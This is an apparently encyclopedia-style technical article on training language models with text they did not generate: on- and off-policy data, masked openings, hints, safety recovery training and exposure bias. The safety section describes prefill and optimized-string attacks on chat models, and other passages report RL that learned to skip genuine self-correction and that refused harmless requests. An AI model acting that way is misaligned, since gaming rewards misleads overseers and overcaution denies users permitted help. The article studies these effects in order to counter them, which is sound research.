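# Training language models on text they did not generate

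## Who wrote the text a model is trained on

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. To produce an answer, software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the model on a very large body of mostly human writing. In post-training, they then use example answers, scores and comparisons to turn the raw predictor into an assistant. The model itself wrote some of the answers used in post-training, but many were written by a person or another model, or are drafts by the model that someone changed.

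The difference matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because much safety and honesty training uses examples that somebody wrote or edited for the model. Experiments are needed to show what the model learns from them. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that a small model that imitated a safe teacher's answers lost more of its safety during later training on school mathematics than one that wrote its own answers and was trained on them with the same teacher.

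### Policies, trajectories and prefixes

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. A model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer the probability

$$\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_{<2}) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is everything in the answer before token $t$. Training by next-token prediction adjusts $\theta$ to make given text more probable. The loss, as RLHF Book's *Definitions* set it out, is the sum of $-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over the tokens. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so surprising tokens dominate.

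The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same object in the terms of reinforcement learning. The model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible next token or action a probability based on what came before. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of tokens in one answer, or of actions in one agent run. The *prefix* is the part already written when the model chooses the next token. Together with the prompt, it serves as the state, like the position on the board in a game. Each chosen token becomes part of the next prefix, so a single odd choice early on changes every prefix after it. The survey therefore distinguishes how often a model reaches a given prefix from what it does once there.

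When developers train a model on existing text, the software supplies the correct preceding text at every position and scores the model's prediction of the next token. This is called *teacher forcing*. Even if the model would have got the second word wrong, it still predicts the third word from text that contains the correct second word.

### Three kinds of training

Supervised fine-tuning applies the next-token loss to example conversations. A *loss mask* marks which tokens the model learns to produce and which it only reads. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on post-training, describes the usual practice. The mask excludes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's messages from the loss, and in a long conversation the model trains on either the last assistant turn or all of them. Just after ChatGPT appeared, about 10,000 good human-written examples could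 produce a leading model. Large filtered sets of model-written answers now work best. In the standard pipeline, which Lambert's *Lecture 7* sketches, a strong model answers a set of prompts and a smaller model trains on its answers. More elaborate versions edit the answers before training.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained usually generates the text it is trained on. The model answers a prompt, the answer receives a score, and the update makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check of the result. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. A penalty also keeps the model being trained close to where it started.

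Preference training uses *preference pairs*, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a person's or an AI's judgment of which is better. Developers can fit a reward model to the pairs and run reinforcement learning against it, or they can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the pairs without a separate reward model. The two answers may come from the model being trained, but public collections contain answers from other models. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) took 2,000 prompts from one of these collections, UltraFeedback, and compared the collection's answers with new ones from each starting model. In all the cases tested, the starting models assigned higher probability to their own answers.

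### On-policy, off-policy, off-model

*On-policy data* are trajectories sampled from the current or nearly current version of the model being trained, under the prompt used in training. *Off-policy data* are all other trajectories, including those from the same model under a different prompt or at an earlier stage. *Off-model data* are off-policy data written by a different model or a person. *Supplied text* is anything in the model's turn that the model did not sample.

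The first two terms are older than language models. In classical reinforcement learning, according to the lecture *Off-policy methods with approximation*, off-policy learning involves a target policy, which the learner is studying, and a separate behaviour policy, which picks the actions. RLHF Book notes that "on-policy" in reinforcement learning means data from exactly the current form of the agent, but that people who work on preference tuning use it more loosely to include answers from the same version of the model, such as the checkpoint before preference training began. Zhao and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which replayed answers from earlier policies are off-policy. They also warn against confusing the on-policy/off-policy distinction with *offline* and *online*, which concern whether the dataset is fixed or keeps growing during training.

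Who wrote a text, which of its tokens the model learns to produce, and what reward or label is attached to it are three separate questions that are often confused. The loss mask determines the second. The same human-written answer can be a plain target, the preferred or rejected response in a preference pair, or context that the model reads but isn't trained to reproduce.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* treats who writes the training text and how much feedback it gets as separate properties of a training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from outside the model and every token gets feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, but the feedback is sparse, often one score for the whole answer. In *on-policy distillation*, the student model writes the text and a teacher model gives dense feedback by scoring each token.

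Data can be on-policy even when the loss is supervised. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) sampled eight answers per question from the current model, kept the correct ones under 3,500 tokens, and trained on those with no reward beyond the filter. With fresh samples at every step, a 7-billion-parameter model quickly learned to give shorter answers and kept its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark. A comparison run drew new samples only after the equivalent of 50 steps. Its answers shortened only modestly, and its accuracy fell substantially. Both runs used the model's own answers and the same filter, so the age of the samples probably explains the difference.

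### How far off is off-policy?

Suppose that after some prefix only two tokens are possible, "yes" and "no". The model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The source of the training text gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The standard measure of the gap is the *KL divergence*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which averages the log-ratio of the two probabilities over draws from the distribution named first. With the source first it comes to $0.6 \ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 \ln(0.4/0.1) \approx 0.31$ nats, the nat being the unit that natural logarithms give. With the model first it is about 0.23. The order matters because each version counts only the text that its first distribution would actually produce.

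A single "yes" from the source is identical to a single "yes" from the model, but the two produce it at different frequencies. Trainers who want to correct for this difference weight each token by the model's probability divided by the source's (1.5 for "yes", 0.25 for "no"). Text from another author can also match the model's distribution. If a person answered "yes" nine times in ten at this prefix, as the model does, their text would be off-model but have a divergence of zero.

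Real training runs have measurable gaps of this kind. In *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter student by on-policy distillation while letting the source, the system that wrote the answers, drift from the student in various ways. They measured the drift as KL(source ‖ student) per token. They counted a run as failed if the student ended at least 20% further from its teacher than in a standard run and a statistical test ruled out chance. The last column below applies each figure to the example by giving the source's probability of "yes" that would produce the same divergence from a model with a probability of 0.9.

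| Source of the answers | Nats per token | Equivalent chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Current weights, standard sampling software | 0.0008 | 0.89 |
| Weights up to eight updates old | 0.0028 | 0.88 |
| The untrained student, against the student 100 or 200 steps later | 0.082 | 0.76 |
| Largest gap at which training still worked | 0.184 | 0.68 |
| Smallest gap at which training failed | 0.39 | 0.56 |

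(The translation spreads the gap evenly over all tokens. In real text a few tokens may carry most of it.)

Even the top row is not zero, because developers sample answers with one program and compute updates with another. The two programs round their arithmetic differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes nominally on-policy answers off-policy. The exact criterion in *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) is that each sampled token should have the same probability at sampling and at training. Ordinary systems fall slightly short of this, which is why the definition of on-policy data includes the words "nearly current".

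No single threshold defines "nearly". On the same student, two common reinforcement learning methods stopped working at about 12 and 60 times the standard gap, while on-policy distillation still worked at more than 200 times. Yu and colleagues also found that a 1.5-billion-parameter student did far worse than the larger one at a similar gap. The gap had a different cause in that case, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, but it is evidence against applying one model's threshold to another.

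### Five hard cases

Answers that a model wrote under a different system prompt are off-policy but not off-model. For example, *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* told models to talk like a pirate, then trained the same models on their answers under a normal prompt. Performance hardly fell, except on an instruction-following test that directly penalizes pirate style. The change of prompt affects the probability of some tokens more than others. *P^2O* (2026) trains a model on answers it wrote with a helpful template in its prompt, but removes the template for training. It compares each token's probability with and without the template and discards tokens for which the ratio falls outside the range from 0.01 to 10. If the special prompt stays in place during training, the data are on-policy again, though perhaps far from the model's usual writing. *Conditional misalignment* (2026)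 makes this point about its own on-policy condition, in which the models answered and were trained under the same special system prompt.

An answer the model wrote at an earlier checkpoint is strictly off-policy, though preference tuning's looser usage counts it as on-policy, and it is never off-model. In the table, answers eight updates old do almost no harm, while answers a hundred updates old do a good deal more. A fixed set of the model's own answers also ages as training proceeds. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unmodified samples, which start at a divergence of zero on average, and its instruction-following got worse at any practical learning rate. They tentatively explain that each finite batch differs a little from the average, so the update changes the weights, and the remaining samples then come from a slightly different model than the one being trained.

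If a person changes one word of the model's answer, the trajectory becomes off-policy, and off-model at that word. Suppose the model wrote "The train leaves at nine, so arrive by half past eight", and an editor changes "nine" to "ten". Everything before the edit is still an ordinary sample. The new word is supplied text, and if the model had given it a probability of 0.001, it adds 6.9 to the loss. The model wrote "half past eight" after "nine", and might well have written something else after "ten". If the editor had stopped at "ten" and let the model finish the sentence again, the ending would be on-policy given the new prefix.

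When the training text is the best of 64 samples, the model wrote every candidate under the right prompt, so the winner is on-policy by authorship. Its distribution still differs from that of the model's ordinary answers, because selection favours answers that the model gives rarely. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the divergence of the best of $n$ answers from ordinary ones is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Earlier work had treated this bound as the exact value, but the true divergence can be far lower. When only two answers are possible and equally likely, it never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws. For $n = 64$ the bound is 3.17 nats over the whole answer, or about 0.006 per token for a 500-token answer, which is not far above the figure for the eight-updates-old weights.

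The per-token average can mislead, though. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled from a model until it solved problems that it almost never solves in 512 attempts. They call the resulting solutions "very off-policy" even though the model wrote them all. If one try in a thousand succeeds, keeping only the successes gives a distribution that diverges from the model's own by just 6.9 nats per solution. But when they gave the model longer and longer openings of these solutions, its accuracy stayed near zero until the opening reached a key idea and then jumped, so a few decisive steps probably account for much of the improbability.

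A *prefill* is text supplied at the start of the model's turn, or in one of its earlier turns, which the model then continues. The reply as a whole is off-policy, and it is also off-model if another model or a person wrote the opening. The continuation is on-policy given the prefix. The loss mask determines whether the model is also trained to produce the opening. Setlur and colleagues took openings from the rare successful solutions, had the current model finish them, and masked the openings so that reinforcement learning applied only to the continuations. The model therefore trained only on tokens it had generated itself, but from starting points it would seldom have reached alone. Although the openings were masked, training only on problems that included them substantially improved the model's performance on the same problems without them.

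## Training a model to continue text it was given

When someone else writes the opening of a reply and the model writes the rest, the trainer can mask the opening, train on it as a target, or train on it at a reduced weight. The model learns different things in each case, even if the text and the final score are identical.

### What the loss does with the opening

Write $u$ for the supplied opening and $v$ for the model's continuation. The probability of a reply is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm splits at the point where the author changes:

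$$\log \pi_\theta(u, v \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(u \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, u).$$

The first term depends on how likely the model is to produce this opening, and the second depends on how it continues from there. Training moves the weights along a gradient, the direction in which some quantity rises fastest, and each term has its own gradient.

Usually the quantity that matters is success in deployment, where nobody supplies $u$. Let $s$ be the chance that a continuation from $u$ succeeds. Replies that begin with $u$ then contribute $\pi_\theta(u \mid x) \cdot s$ to the overall success rate, and the product rule gives

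$$\nabla\big[\pi_\theta(u \mid x)\, s\big] = \pi_\theta(u \mid x)\,\big[\, s\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(u \mid x) + \nabla s \,\big].$$

Masking the opening out of the loss leaves only $\nabla s$, not scaled by the factor in front of the bracket. Training on the opening as a target adds back $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(u \mid x)$, also unscaled. An importance weight, the model's probability of the opening divided by the source's, restores the factor. The continuation needs no importance weight because the model sampled it.

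Suppose a model would write a certain opening with probability 0.001, the source of the training openings always writes it, and half of the model's continuations from it succeed. Before training, answers with this opening contribute 0.0005 to the model's success rate in deployment, or one success in 2,000 answers.

- **Masked.** Training raises success after the opening from 50% to 100%. The model still writes the opening once in a thousand answers, so the route now contributes 0.001.
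- **Importance-weighted.** The weight is 0.001/1, so the example moves the weights a thousandth as far as it otherwise would. That is the right size for an event the model meets once in a thousand answers, but it nearly deletes the example.
- **Unweighted target.** The model learns to write the opening. If its probability rises to 0.5 and the continuations get no better, the route contributes 0.25. The model would learn a useless or harmful opening just as readily.

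The masked figure assumes that training changes only how the model continues $u$. This would be true of a lookup table with a separate entry for every prefix. But a neural network uses the same weights for all prefixes, so training it to continue $u$ may also change how it begins a text, or how it continues openings it has never seen. Whether masked training is worth doing for ordinary use depends on how much of the learning carries over to other prefixes.

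The exact importance weight is the product of one ratio per token, so for long openings it varies too much between examples for the updates to be usable. Trainers therefore usually weight each token by its own ratio, which is more stable but not exact. If the opening in the example consists of three tokens with probability 0.1 each, the per-token weight shrinks each token's update tenfold, whereas the exact weight would shrink it a thousandfold.

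### Hard problems with part of the solution supplied

The main reason to supply an opening in reinforcement learning is that the model can't find one itself. The update compares several answers to the same problem, and if all of them fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains both successes and failures as $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the success rate. If the route in the example is the only way to solve the problem, supplying the opening raises $p$ from 0.0005 to 0.5. With groups of eight, the share of groups the model can learn from then rises from about 0.4% to 99%.

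*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, a method that uses importance weights. For each mathematics problem, the model writes seven solutions and is given an eighth, which is a whole solution rather than just an opening, from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The method sets R1's probability of every token to 1, as in the example, so each token's weight is the model's own probability of it. In the first version, training reinforced the parts of R1's solutions to which the model already gave a high probability and neglected the rest. Scores rose quickly, then stalled and ended level with ordinary reinforcement learning. The final version replaces the weight $p$ with $p/(p+0.1)$. This makes the update about ten times larger for a token with a probability of 0.001, and the largest updates fall on tokens with a probability near 0.08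 instead of 0.5.

In *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) begin one answer in each group with part of an R1 solution and have the model finish it. They also train on the opening, without scaling down the update for improbable tokens. The opening's tokens receive the same score as the finished answer, so the update reinforces them only if the answer scores above the group's average. Improbable tokens would produce huge updates under this scheme, so the method trains only on the opening tokens at which the model was most uncertain.

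Both methods trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 45,000 problems. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the models received no solution text at test time.

| Method | Treatment of the supplied text | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | None supplied | 45.5 |
| Reinforcement learning plus a supervised loss | Target throughout | 40.1 |
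| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | Target in the first stage only | 48.2 |
| Yan and colleagues | Target with an adjusted importance weight | 50.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | Opening only, weighted by the final score | 51.8 |

Adding a plain supervised loss gave worse results than supplying no solutions, probably because its updates outweighed those from the reward. Huang and colleagues call their result comparable to LUFFY's, so the gap between the two is weak evidence that either method is better. The gains almost disappear outside mathematics. On three general reasoning tests, ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 57.3, LUFFY 57.8 and the prefix method 58.4, while supervised training followed by reinforcement learning fell to 44.8. The clearest evidence for supplying solutions comes from a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. On a hard set of problems, its reward fell to zero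 under ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily under LUFFY.

### Do the gains survive without the opening?

Setlur and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 hard problems, using the masked method described earlier. To make the openings, they cut one correct solution to each problem at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. They trained on three problems with an opening for every one without. The model's accuracy on a single attempt with no opening rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025, another competition. Across these and a third benchmark, the masked method beat both LUFFY and a plain importance-weighted method by more than 10 points. In the importance-weighted run, some token weights were as small as 0.001, and the updates were noisy, with a sudden spike in size.

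That result seems to conflict with the gains Huang and colleagues got by training on the opening, but the starting models differed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged only 19.0 on the six benchmarks before training, so it had a lot to learn from R1's way of writing. Setlur and colleagues' model had already trained on long reasoning from other models, and it mainly lacked the key idea for each problem.

In the masked runs, a quarter of the problems had no prefix, so some of the gain could come from direct practice. But training only on problems with prefixes also improved accuracy on problems without them. Accuracy rose first near the prefix lengths used in training, then on shorter prefixes, and eventually on problems with no prefix. When every training prefix was very long, the improvement took much longer to reach problems without a prefix, but it was measurable after 800 steps. Learning did spread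 beyond the supplied prefix, and the improvement was far larger than the 0.0005 that the example's arithmetic allows without such spread.

It is less clear how improvement spreads from problems with openings to bare ones. Setlur and colleagues prove that a model that does as well as possible on a mixture of the two also does as well as possible on the bare problems, provided the openings come from correct solutions that some version of the model could produce. The two goals therefore don't conflict at the optimum, but the proof doesn't explain why practice on one kind of problem should improve the other during training.

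Copying the opening explains at most part of the improvement. On one problem, more than half of the openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in about 90% of its continuations. As training went on, the model used that theorem less and turned to another, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of its answers at the start. Its answers to the problem without an opening shifted in the same way, although it had never trained on the problem in that form. In another test, Setlur and colleagues placed a related problem and its solution before the target problem. The model then solved the target problem within four attempts 63% of the time, compared with 18% after ordinary reinforcement learning on that problem alone. It also reached 60% on the related problem, which had only been part of its context. The extra benefit disappeared when the problem placed first was unrelated.

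In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) give the model short openings of solutions written by people or another source and tell it to build on them, but never use the openings as training targets. The model often reconsiders the supplied steps as it reasons. It therefore practises from positions close to those it would reach alone, and what it learns there still applies without the opening. With a 4-billion-parameter model, their method solved 10% more of the hard training problems than standard reinforcement learning did. Single-attempt accuracy on competition problems reached up to 58%, compared with 48% before training. When they added easier problems to the training set instead, the model improved on those but stalled on the hard ones.

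A supplied text can also make a problem so easy that the model learns little it can use later. Xia and colleagues study hints added to the question, not to the reply, and contrast "try factoring the left-hand side" with a hint that does the factoring. They define a correct answer's *hint reliance* as its log-probability with the hint minus its log-probability without it. If $\rho$ is the average reliance of correct answers and $p_h$ the success rate with the hint, then the success rate without it satisfies

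$$p \geq p_h\, e^{-\rho}.$$

A reliance of 6.9 nats gives the same factor of a thousand as in the example, so if a hint raises success to 50%, the bound guarantees only 0.05% without it. The bound describes the model when it is measured and doesn't predict what training will do. Xia and colleagues use the bound to choose hints. They train a second model to write hints that produce mixed results and have low reliance, and they report better results than with earlier hint methods.

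Another way to limit dependence is to supply less of the text as training proceeds. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sets the length of the opening for each problem according to the model's past rewards. The method solved problems that reinforcement learning alone did not. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar practice for a large production model, which added part of a worked line of reasoning to hard questions and shrank that part over time, faster for questions the model could already sometimes answer.

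### Recovering from a bad opening

Safety training uses the same split for the opposite purpose. It supplies an opening the model should never write and teaches the model to abandon it.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed why models needed this training in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Safety training can make a harmful answer improbable by making only its first word improbable, leaving what the model would write after that word unchanged. They compared chat models with their versions before safety training and found that the two differed mostly in the first few tokens of a harmful answer. Ordinary training does little to change later tokens, because people don't write example answers that start to comply and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal never samples a bad opening it could learn to recover from. The factor $\pi_\theta(u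 \mid x)$, the probability that the model writes the opening $u$ itself, is close to zero, so training gives almost no reward for recovering. But many systems let users write the start of the model's reply, which makes the factor 1 for the opening they choose.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. In half of the cases, 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer came before the refusal. They also mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its other behaviour. In the harmful examples, the loss covered only the refusal, so the model learned to refuse after a harmful opening without learning to write the opening itself. Training a model to admit mistakes that someone wrote for it also depends on excluding the supplied text from the loss. With five tokens of a harmful answer supplied, the share of harmful replies fell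 from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model also became more resistant to attacks that supplied no opening, but the improvement was smaller. The success rate of an attack that adds an optimized string to the request fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.

Those refusals were also supplied text. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning, so that the model learned from its own attempts to return to a safe answer. They worked with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a 32-billion-parameter model had to continue 200 words of unsafe reasoning, its share of safe answers to a set of harmful requests fell from 72% to 35%.

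RECAP supplies the model with reasoning that leans the wrong way, towards compliance when the request is harmful and towards refusal when it is harmless. The reward depends on the final answer, and the loss covers only the text after the supplied reasoning. The training set held 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems without supplied reasoning. The table below compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts, for an 8-billion-parameter model. Higher is better in every row.

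| Test | Before | Ordinary RL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with a bad opening: safe answers | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| The same requests with no opening: safe answers | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Disguised harmful requests, no opening: safe answers | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Harmless requests: helpfulness score | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |

The openings in the test came from a different model than those used in training, so familiarity with one model's writing doesn't fully explain the first row. The third row is better evidence of transfer, since neither the disguises nor the missing opening matched the recovery examples. The last row shows that ordinary reinforcement learning achieved some of its safety by refusing harmless requests, while RECAP did not. A 14-billion-parameter model showed similar gains on the first and third tests, but on the second and fourth it scored the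 same with either method.

Peng and colleagues also varied the openings. Supplying one for half of the harmful requests worked better than supplying one for all of them. The derivation suggests this is because masking the opening gives the model no direct practice at starting a response, so some requests have to come without one. Openings of 700 words did worse than openings of 500, and openings with safe reasoning did worse than none.

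In mathematics, by contrast, the method depended on good openings. The formula for mixed groups probably explains the difference. On a hard problem, a good opening raises the success rate from near zero to somewhere in the middle, where the answers differ and the model can learn from comparing them. On a harmful request that the model already handles fairly well, a good opening raises the success rate to nearly 100%, which leaves almost nothing to learn from the comparison. A bad opening makes some of the answers fail again, so the model can learn from the differences.

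### Repairing one's own mistakes

A model that can correct mistakes it was given cannot always correct its own. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked models to improve a first attempt without telling them whether it was right. One method they tested paired wrong answers with correct ones and fine-tuned the model to write the correct answer after the wrong one.

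After this training, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, up from 47.3%. But while a second attempt at its own programs had raised its accuracy by 3.0 points before training, it lowered accuracy by 1.8 points afterwards. Kumar and colleagues' own method, SCoRe, has the model write both attempts during reinforcement learning. It did about as well on PaLM 2's programs, at 60.6%, so a test using only another model's mistakes would have shown almost no difference between the two methods. But with SCoRe, a second attempt at the model's own programs raised accuracy by 12.2 points.

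The model itself had written the wrong answers used for fine-tuning, before training began. In a similar run on mathematics, the model's mistakes changed during training while the training data stayed the same. The model got steadily better at correcting first attempts from its starting version, but markedly worse at correcting its current ones.

Fresh samples removed that mismatch but left another problem. When Kumar and colleagues ran standard reinforcement learning over two attempts, the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. On the training problems, this earns as much reward as correcting mistakes does. SCoRe therefore starts by training the model to improve its second attempt, with a penalty that keeps the first close to the original model's. It then adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. On mathematics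 problems, the second attempt scored 4.4 points higher than the first with both parts, 2.2 points higher without the first stage, and 2.6 points higher without the bonus.

Recovery from bad openings transferred so well in the safety experiments probably because the task itself is easier to transfer. Much the same refusal fits after almost any harmful opening, whoever wrote it, but to repair a calculation the model has to find the particular step that went wrong. Reinforcement learning can't fully explain the transfer, because Qi and colleagues used supervised examples with supplied refusals. Supplied mistakes can still be useful for training a model to repair calculations if the model writes the repair. Kumar and colleagues sometimes started SCoRe's second attempt from old first attempts and found that this could help considerably, especially with little data. Peng and colleagues leave open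 which flawed mathematical reasoning would make good training openings, since a flawed start can still lead to a right answer.

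## Why errors grow when a model learns only from another author's text

When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a fixed set of its old mistakes, it got worse at correcting its current ones. The general problem is that a model continues text from another source in training but continues its own text in use. Language model researchers call this *exposure bias*. In imitation learning, where a program learns a task such as driving from recordings of an expert, the usual name is compounding error.

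### From one slip to many

The argument for exposure bias has four premises:

1. Teacher forcing trains the model only on prefixes that the author wrote.
2. In use, the model continues prefixes that it wrote itself.
3. Sooner or later the model picks a token that the author would not have picked, and the resulting prefix is unlike those in the training text.
4. The training loss does not measure errors on such prefixes, so the error rate there could be anything, and one slip can lead to many.

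Good drivers, for example, stay near the middle of the road, so recordings of them rarely show how to get back from the edge. If a program trained on these recordings drifts to the edge, it has few examples to go by. Written mathematics has the same gap, because authors usually delete a wrong line before anyone else reads the solution.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give bounds on how fast such errors can add up. Let $T$ be the number of steps in a trajectory, and $\varepsilon$ the learner's chance of a mistake per step on the author's own prefixes. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost. An earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell gives

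$$J(\text{learner}) \leq J(\text{author}) + T^2 \varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ counts the chances to slip, and the other counts the steps that a slip can spoil. Now suppose that the author, taking over right after any single mistake, could finish the task at an extra cost of at most $u$. Let $\varepsilon'$ be the learner's chance of a mistake per step on the prefixes it reaches by itself. Then

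$$J(\text{learner}) \leq J(\text{author}) + uT\varepsilon'.$$

If the author could recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to length. But $\varepsilon'$ can be much larger than $\varepsilon$. The second bound is useful only if training lowers the error rate on the learner's own prefixes, which requires corrective feedback on those prefixes.

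If a learner slips with probability $\varepsilon = 0.01$ at each of $T = 100$ steps and never recovers, the chance that it is off course at step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$, which sums to about 37 steps off course. At the same slip rate, a learner that recovers immediately spends about 1 step off course, and one that needs five steps to recover from each slip spends about 5.

| Chance of a slip per step | Steps | Off course, no recovery | Off course, immediate recovery | $T^2\varepsilon$ |
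|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 37 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |

In the first row, the bound equals the length of the whole trajectory, so it rules nothing out. The second and third rows show the quadratic growth. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the time off course without recovery, but only doubles it with recovery. Real text falls between the two columns, because an unusual word often does no harm but a false step in a proof can invalidate everything after it.

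### Asking the author again

Ross and colleagues' own method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the author's corrections on the learner's prefixes. It works in rounds:

1. The author performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner performs the task and reaches states of its own, including states that follow its mistakes.
3. For each of those states, the author names the action they would have taken. The author only labels the states, and the learner's own actions decide where the trajectory goes next.
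4. The new labels join all the earlier ones, a new policy trains on the whole collection, and the process returns to the second step.
5. After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation.

The author can also take over for some steps in early rounds, because the first policies make many mistakes and visit states that later policies will never reach.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the average error of the single policy that best imitates the author over all the states visited. The guarantee therefore depends on the learner being able to imitate the author in those states, and on the author being able to recover from them. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a human driver's steering as the expert,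 and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planner as the expert. It beat earlier methods on both.

For text, this would mean asking a person to supply the next word for thousands of half-finished and often mistaken answers. Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2015, avoids this. During training, it replaces some of the correct preceding tokens with the model's own samples, and replaces more as training goes on, but it keeps the next token of the original text as the target. Bengio and colleagues reported gains in image captioning, among other tasks.

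Ferenc Huszár objected in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) that when the model's own words replace the correct ones in the prefix, the target may no longer fit. Suppose the training texts are "New York" and "Los Angeles", equally often, and the model's own first word always replaces the correct one. Half the time that the model writes "New", the training text is "Los Angeles", so the target is "Angeles". The best possible model under this loss therefore gives "York" and "Angeles" a probability of 0.5 each after either first word. Half of its outputs are "New Angeles" or "Los York", and more data doesn't change this. Teacher forcing avoids the problem because its best possible model reproduces the true frequencies. DAgger also avoids it because the author supplies the next word for the prefix the model actually wrote.

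### When plain imitation is enough

The four premises are weaker than they look. The second, that the model continues its own text, is partly the developer's choice. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* examined real multi-turn conversations with four models and found that answers often stayed about as good with as little as a tenth of the context. Of the users' messages, 36.4% needed nothing from earlier in the conversation. When the models did read their own earlier replies, errors and quirks of style sometimes carried over from turn to turn. A developer can prevent this by leaving out old replies, but within a single long answer the model still has to read what it has just written.

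A more general reply comes from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They studied imitation with the ordinary next-token loss and followed whole trajectories instead of single steps. Take an author who always does the same thing in the same situation. Until the model and the author first disagree, they have produced the same prefix. The chance that they disagree anywhere in a trajectory is therefore the same on the model's own text as on the author's, and drift cannot increase it. A disagreement can cost no more than the largest possible total reward, $R$. With $n$ trajectories from the author and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, the loss in performance is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at most

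$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The length $T$ does not appear. If a task gives a reward at every step, $R$ grows with $T$, and the loss grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

This is consistent with the 37 steps off course in the earlier example. That example fixed the error rate at 1% per step, so 63% of 100-step trajectories contain a slip. Foster and colleagues instead limit the share of trajectories that contain any slip. If that share were 1%, a learner that never recovered would spend at most 1 step in 100 off course on average. The outcome depends on whether the error per step falls as trajectories get longer, and under their assumptions it does.

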